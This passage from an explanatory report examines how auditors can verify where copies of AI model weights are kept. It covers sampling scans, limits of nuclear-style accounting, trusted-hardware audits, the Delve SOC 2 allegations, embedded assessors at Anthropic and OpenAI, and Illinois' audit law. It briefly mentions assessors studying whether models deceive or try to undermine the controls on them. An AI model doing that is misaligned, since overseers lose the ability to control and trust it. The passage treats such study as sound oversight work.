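| 1,000 | 70% | 33% |
| 1,895 | 95% | 63% |
| 2,850 | Over 99.9% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 100% |

Sampling 460 blocks works well for detecting damage to a file because losing 1% of the file means losing nearly 5 million blocks. It works less well here because the auditor is looking for only three locations, or perhaps one.

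The developer's own search of 2,850 locations is weaker evidence than the table suggests. The table's figures are for locations chosen at random, but the developer left out backup tapes and customers' machines, which are among the most likely places for a forgotten copy.

The auditor needs to scan everything automatically. If each location holds 20 TB of data that can be read at 2 GB per second, scanning all the locations at once takes just under three hours. The tapes will take longer because someone has to load them. The software should list every file, or group of files, large enough to hold a usable version of the model, then compare these files with the manifest and look for compressed and altered versions. It can't recognise an encrypted copy, so the developer must either account for each large encrypted file or decrypt it.

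The auditor should also test the scan. One way is to hide harmless test files around the storage, some of them renamed, compressed or split into pieces. If the scan finds 20 out of 20, the auditor can be 95% confident that it would find at least 86% of similar files. Finding 59 out of 59 would raise the 86% to 95%. The developer's staff shouldn't know where the test files are or what they look like.

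### Why nuclear accounting doesn't work for weights

Proposals for verifying AI agreements often borrow ideas from nuclear inspections. Nuclear plants keep a running balance of their material. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg. It should have 105 kg left. If inspectors measure only 97 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for, which is the amount the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as potentially enough for a bomb. Stealing plutonium always reduces the amount left at the plant, but measurements are never exact, and a plant that handles tonnes of material could lose a little without anyone noticing.

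If a developer starts with 40 copies of its weights, makes 3 and deletes 2, an auditor should find 41. The auditor will still find 41 if someone has secretly copied one of them, because the original is still there. Comparing the expected and actual counts can reveal only that a listed copy has disappeared, for example because someone took a drive home.

The search for undeclared nuclear sites is a closer comparison. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the declared sites they had been checking. The International Atomic Energy Agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity, including by sampling for traces of uranium. A file of model weights on an unplugged drive leaves no comparable trace in a building.

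### Auditing without receiving the weights

An auditor who takes the weights away for testing creates another copy, but most of the custody audit doesn't require this. The scanning software can run on the developer's machines and return only file names, sizes, hashes and matches. For more sensitive material, Gomez and colleagues describe "clean rooms", where auditors can examine information without removing it, and limits on how long auditors have access and how much they can retrieve.

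Some audits also need to run the model, for example to check whether a safety claim is true of a particular weight file. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that does this inside a trusted execution environment. (Imamura's similarly named paper appeared a year later.) Their method has four main steps:

1. The protected environment starts and produces a hardware attestation, which the developer and the auditor both check.
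2. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test questions and the program that scores the answers.
3. The environment decrypts everything, runs the test and produces a single result.
4. It publishes a signed record that ties the result to the hashes of the weights, the questions and the scoring program.

The auditor tests the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions, so the developer can't train the model on them to improve its score. A customer can later ask for evidence that the model answering its prompts has the same hash as the model in the record.

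The environment can also compress a model and sign a record linking the hashes of the full and compressed versions. This record would be useful in a custody register.

Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. They used Amazon's protected environment, which runs models on an ordinary processor instead of an AI chip. This made it slow and expensive:

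| | Protected environment | Ordinary processor | AI chip without protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |

By these figures, the protected environment costs about 48 times as much as the AI chip. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the ordinary processor with the AI chip. A test that used 10 million tokens would cost $580 instead of $12, which is trivial compared with the auditor's fees. Time is a bigger problem, because the test would take one machine about 63 days instead of 14 hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that uses protected AI chips to cost about five times as much as ordinary testing.

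As with any hardware attestation, the result depends on trusting the hardware's maker, Amazon in the prototype. If Amazon also stores the developer's weights, the auditor is relying on one company for two kinds of evidence. The signed record identifies only the file that the machine tested, so it can replace part of the custody audit's second step but none of the third.

### How audits go wrong

An accurate audit can still mislead if the auditor examines the wrong part of the company. Brundage and colleagues describe an auditor who examines a company's flagship product but overlooks riskier versions elsewhere, such as "custom model weights transferred to a datacenter controlled by a customer". Copy 39 in Oslo is such a copy. Brundage and colleagues also describe companies that protect their public service well but leave weight storage exposed.

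The audited company also normally chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports too many problems may not get next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, imposing a waiting period on people who move between auditors and AI companies, and creating a body to check the auditors. At AAL-3, they want someone other than the audited company to pay. For a custody audit, a group of customers could share the cost and choose the auditor.

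Auditors also depend on evidence that the company supplies, and an engineer can take a screenshot of an empty folder after moving the files somewhere else. It is much safer for the auditor to run the search, or at least to choose the folder and watch the search.

All these problems are worse if the auditor simply signs what the client provides. In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain security certifications, of arranging this for hundreds of clients. In *Delve*, deepdelver (2026) claimed that the company invented evidence and wrote the auditors' conclusions before the auditors had done any work. The author, who worked for one of Delve's clients, relied mainly on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 of which contained the same sentence about security software.

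Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denied the accusations. Delve said that it automates paperwork and does not issue reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and reach their own conclusions. It described its templates as starting points for customers to edit, and said reports overlap because many companies adopt the same controls.

Shared controls don't explain the identical test results, though they could explain why the reports describe security in similar words. deepdelver found that all 259 Type II reports in the leak omitted the test of whether the company deleted departing customers' data, on the grounds that no customer had left. Even if each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers during the audit period, the chance that all 259 did so would be about one in 600,000.

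According to deepdelver, the final reports published by several clients had the same text as the leaked drafts, apart from a signature. If that is right, Delve would have a weak defence in saying that the auditors would have replaced this wording after doing their tests. However, the allegations come from an anonymous author with a grievance, and they don't show that every client had poor security.

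In April, The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator had dropped Delve. According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Delve removed some audit firms from its network and offered clients free repeat audits, and its chief executive admitted that it "grew too fast and fell short" of its standards.

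Peer review, in which accountants examine other firms' work, has also come under pressure. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new guidance for reviewers. According to CertPro, the AICPA also planned to oversee their SOC 2 reviews more closely from June. But Lema AI, which sells security software, points out that a new audit firm can sell reports for some time before its first peer review.

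Without any special access, a customer who receives a SOC 2 report can look up the audit firm's licence and latest peer review, and contact the firm directly to confirm that the report is genuine. The customer should also read the test results as well as the opinion. For custody, the most informative result may be the one about deletion. If the auditor couldn't test deletion, the report is no evidence that deleted copies are gone.

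### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026 the two companies gave outsiders more access, and for longer, than before. Both had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge that includes working with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from the evaluation organisation METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

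METR studies risk, including incidents and Anthropic's practices, so it might examine how well the company protects its weights. But having access like an employee's does not mean it may scan every storage location, question Amazon and Google about their copies, or visit a data centre unannounced. The ban on seeing model designs would also be a problem for a custody auditor, because tools that recognise altered copies may start with the settings files that describe the design. The auditor would need software that reported matches without showing those files.

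OpenAI followed in November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. Their tasks are narrower:

- Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months.
- Transluce is reviewing the company's tests for behaviour such as deception, in what Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls a six-week pilot.
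- METR is assessing alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Goodfire is analysing models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

None of these tasks is to find out where the weights are or who can use them, but some of the access would be useful for a custody audit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment needs. An auditor with all three could begin to test whether training records match a model.

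Critics argue that the assessors can't talk to enough people. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who said only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

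Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz also quotes terms under which Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo has independent proof. That restriction may be tolerable for most safety research, but it would seriously weaken a custody audit, where the best lead might be an engineer who remembers copying a checkpoint to an old server. The auditor must be able to hear this privately and search the server before anyone can erase it.

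In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argued that six people can't audit a leading AI company. He said two auditors in a large organisation will find real problems in the areas they reach, but "the rest is sampling error dressed up as assurance." Automation partly answers this objection for custody audits. Six people could supervise a scan of 3,000 locations, but they would struggle to investigate every unexplained file it found.

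### Annual audits in Illinois

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary, but Illinois will require outside audits starting in 2028. Its law on advanced AI, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

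The usefulness of an annual audit for custody depends on its scope. If the auditor measures a developer against the developer's own safety framework, and the framework promises "strong protection for model weights", the auditor can review the protection without counting the copies. A framework that promises a complete register would give the auditor a specific claim to test. A developer whose customers care about custody could also pay the same auditor to perform the seven steps during the same visit.

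Custody can also change within half an hour, so an annual audit can quickly become out of date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit conclusions state the assumptions they depend on and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. An assurance report on the developer's 40 copies should therefore expire as soon as the developer opens a new site or sends the weights to another customer, even if the next audit is ten months away.
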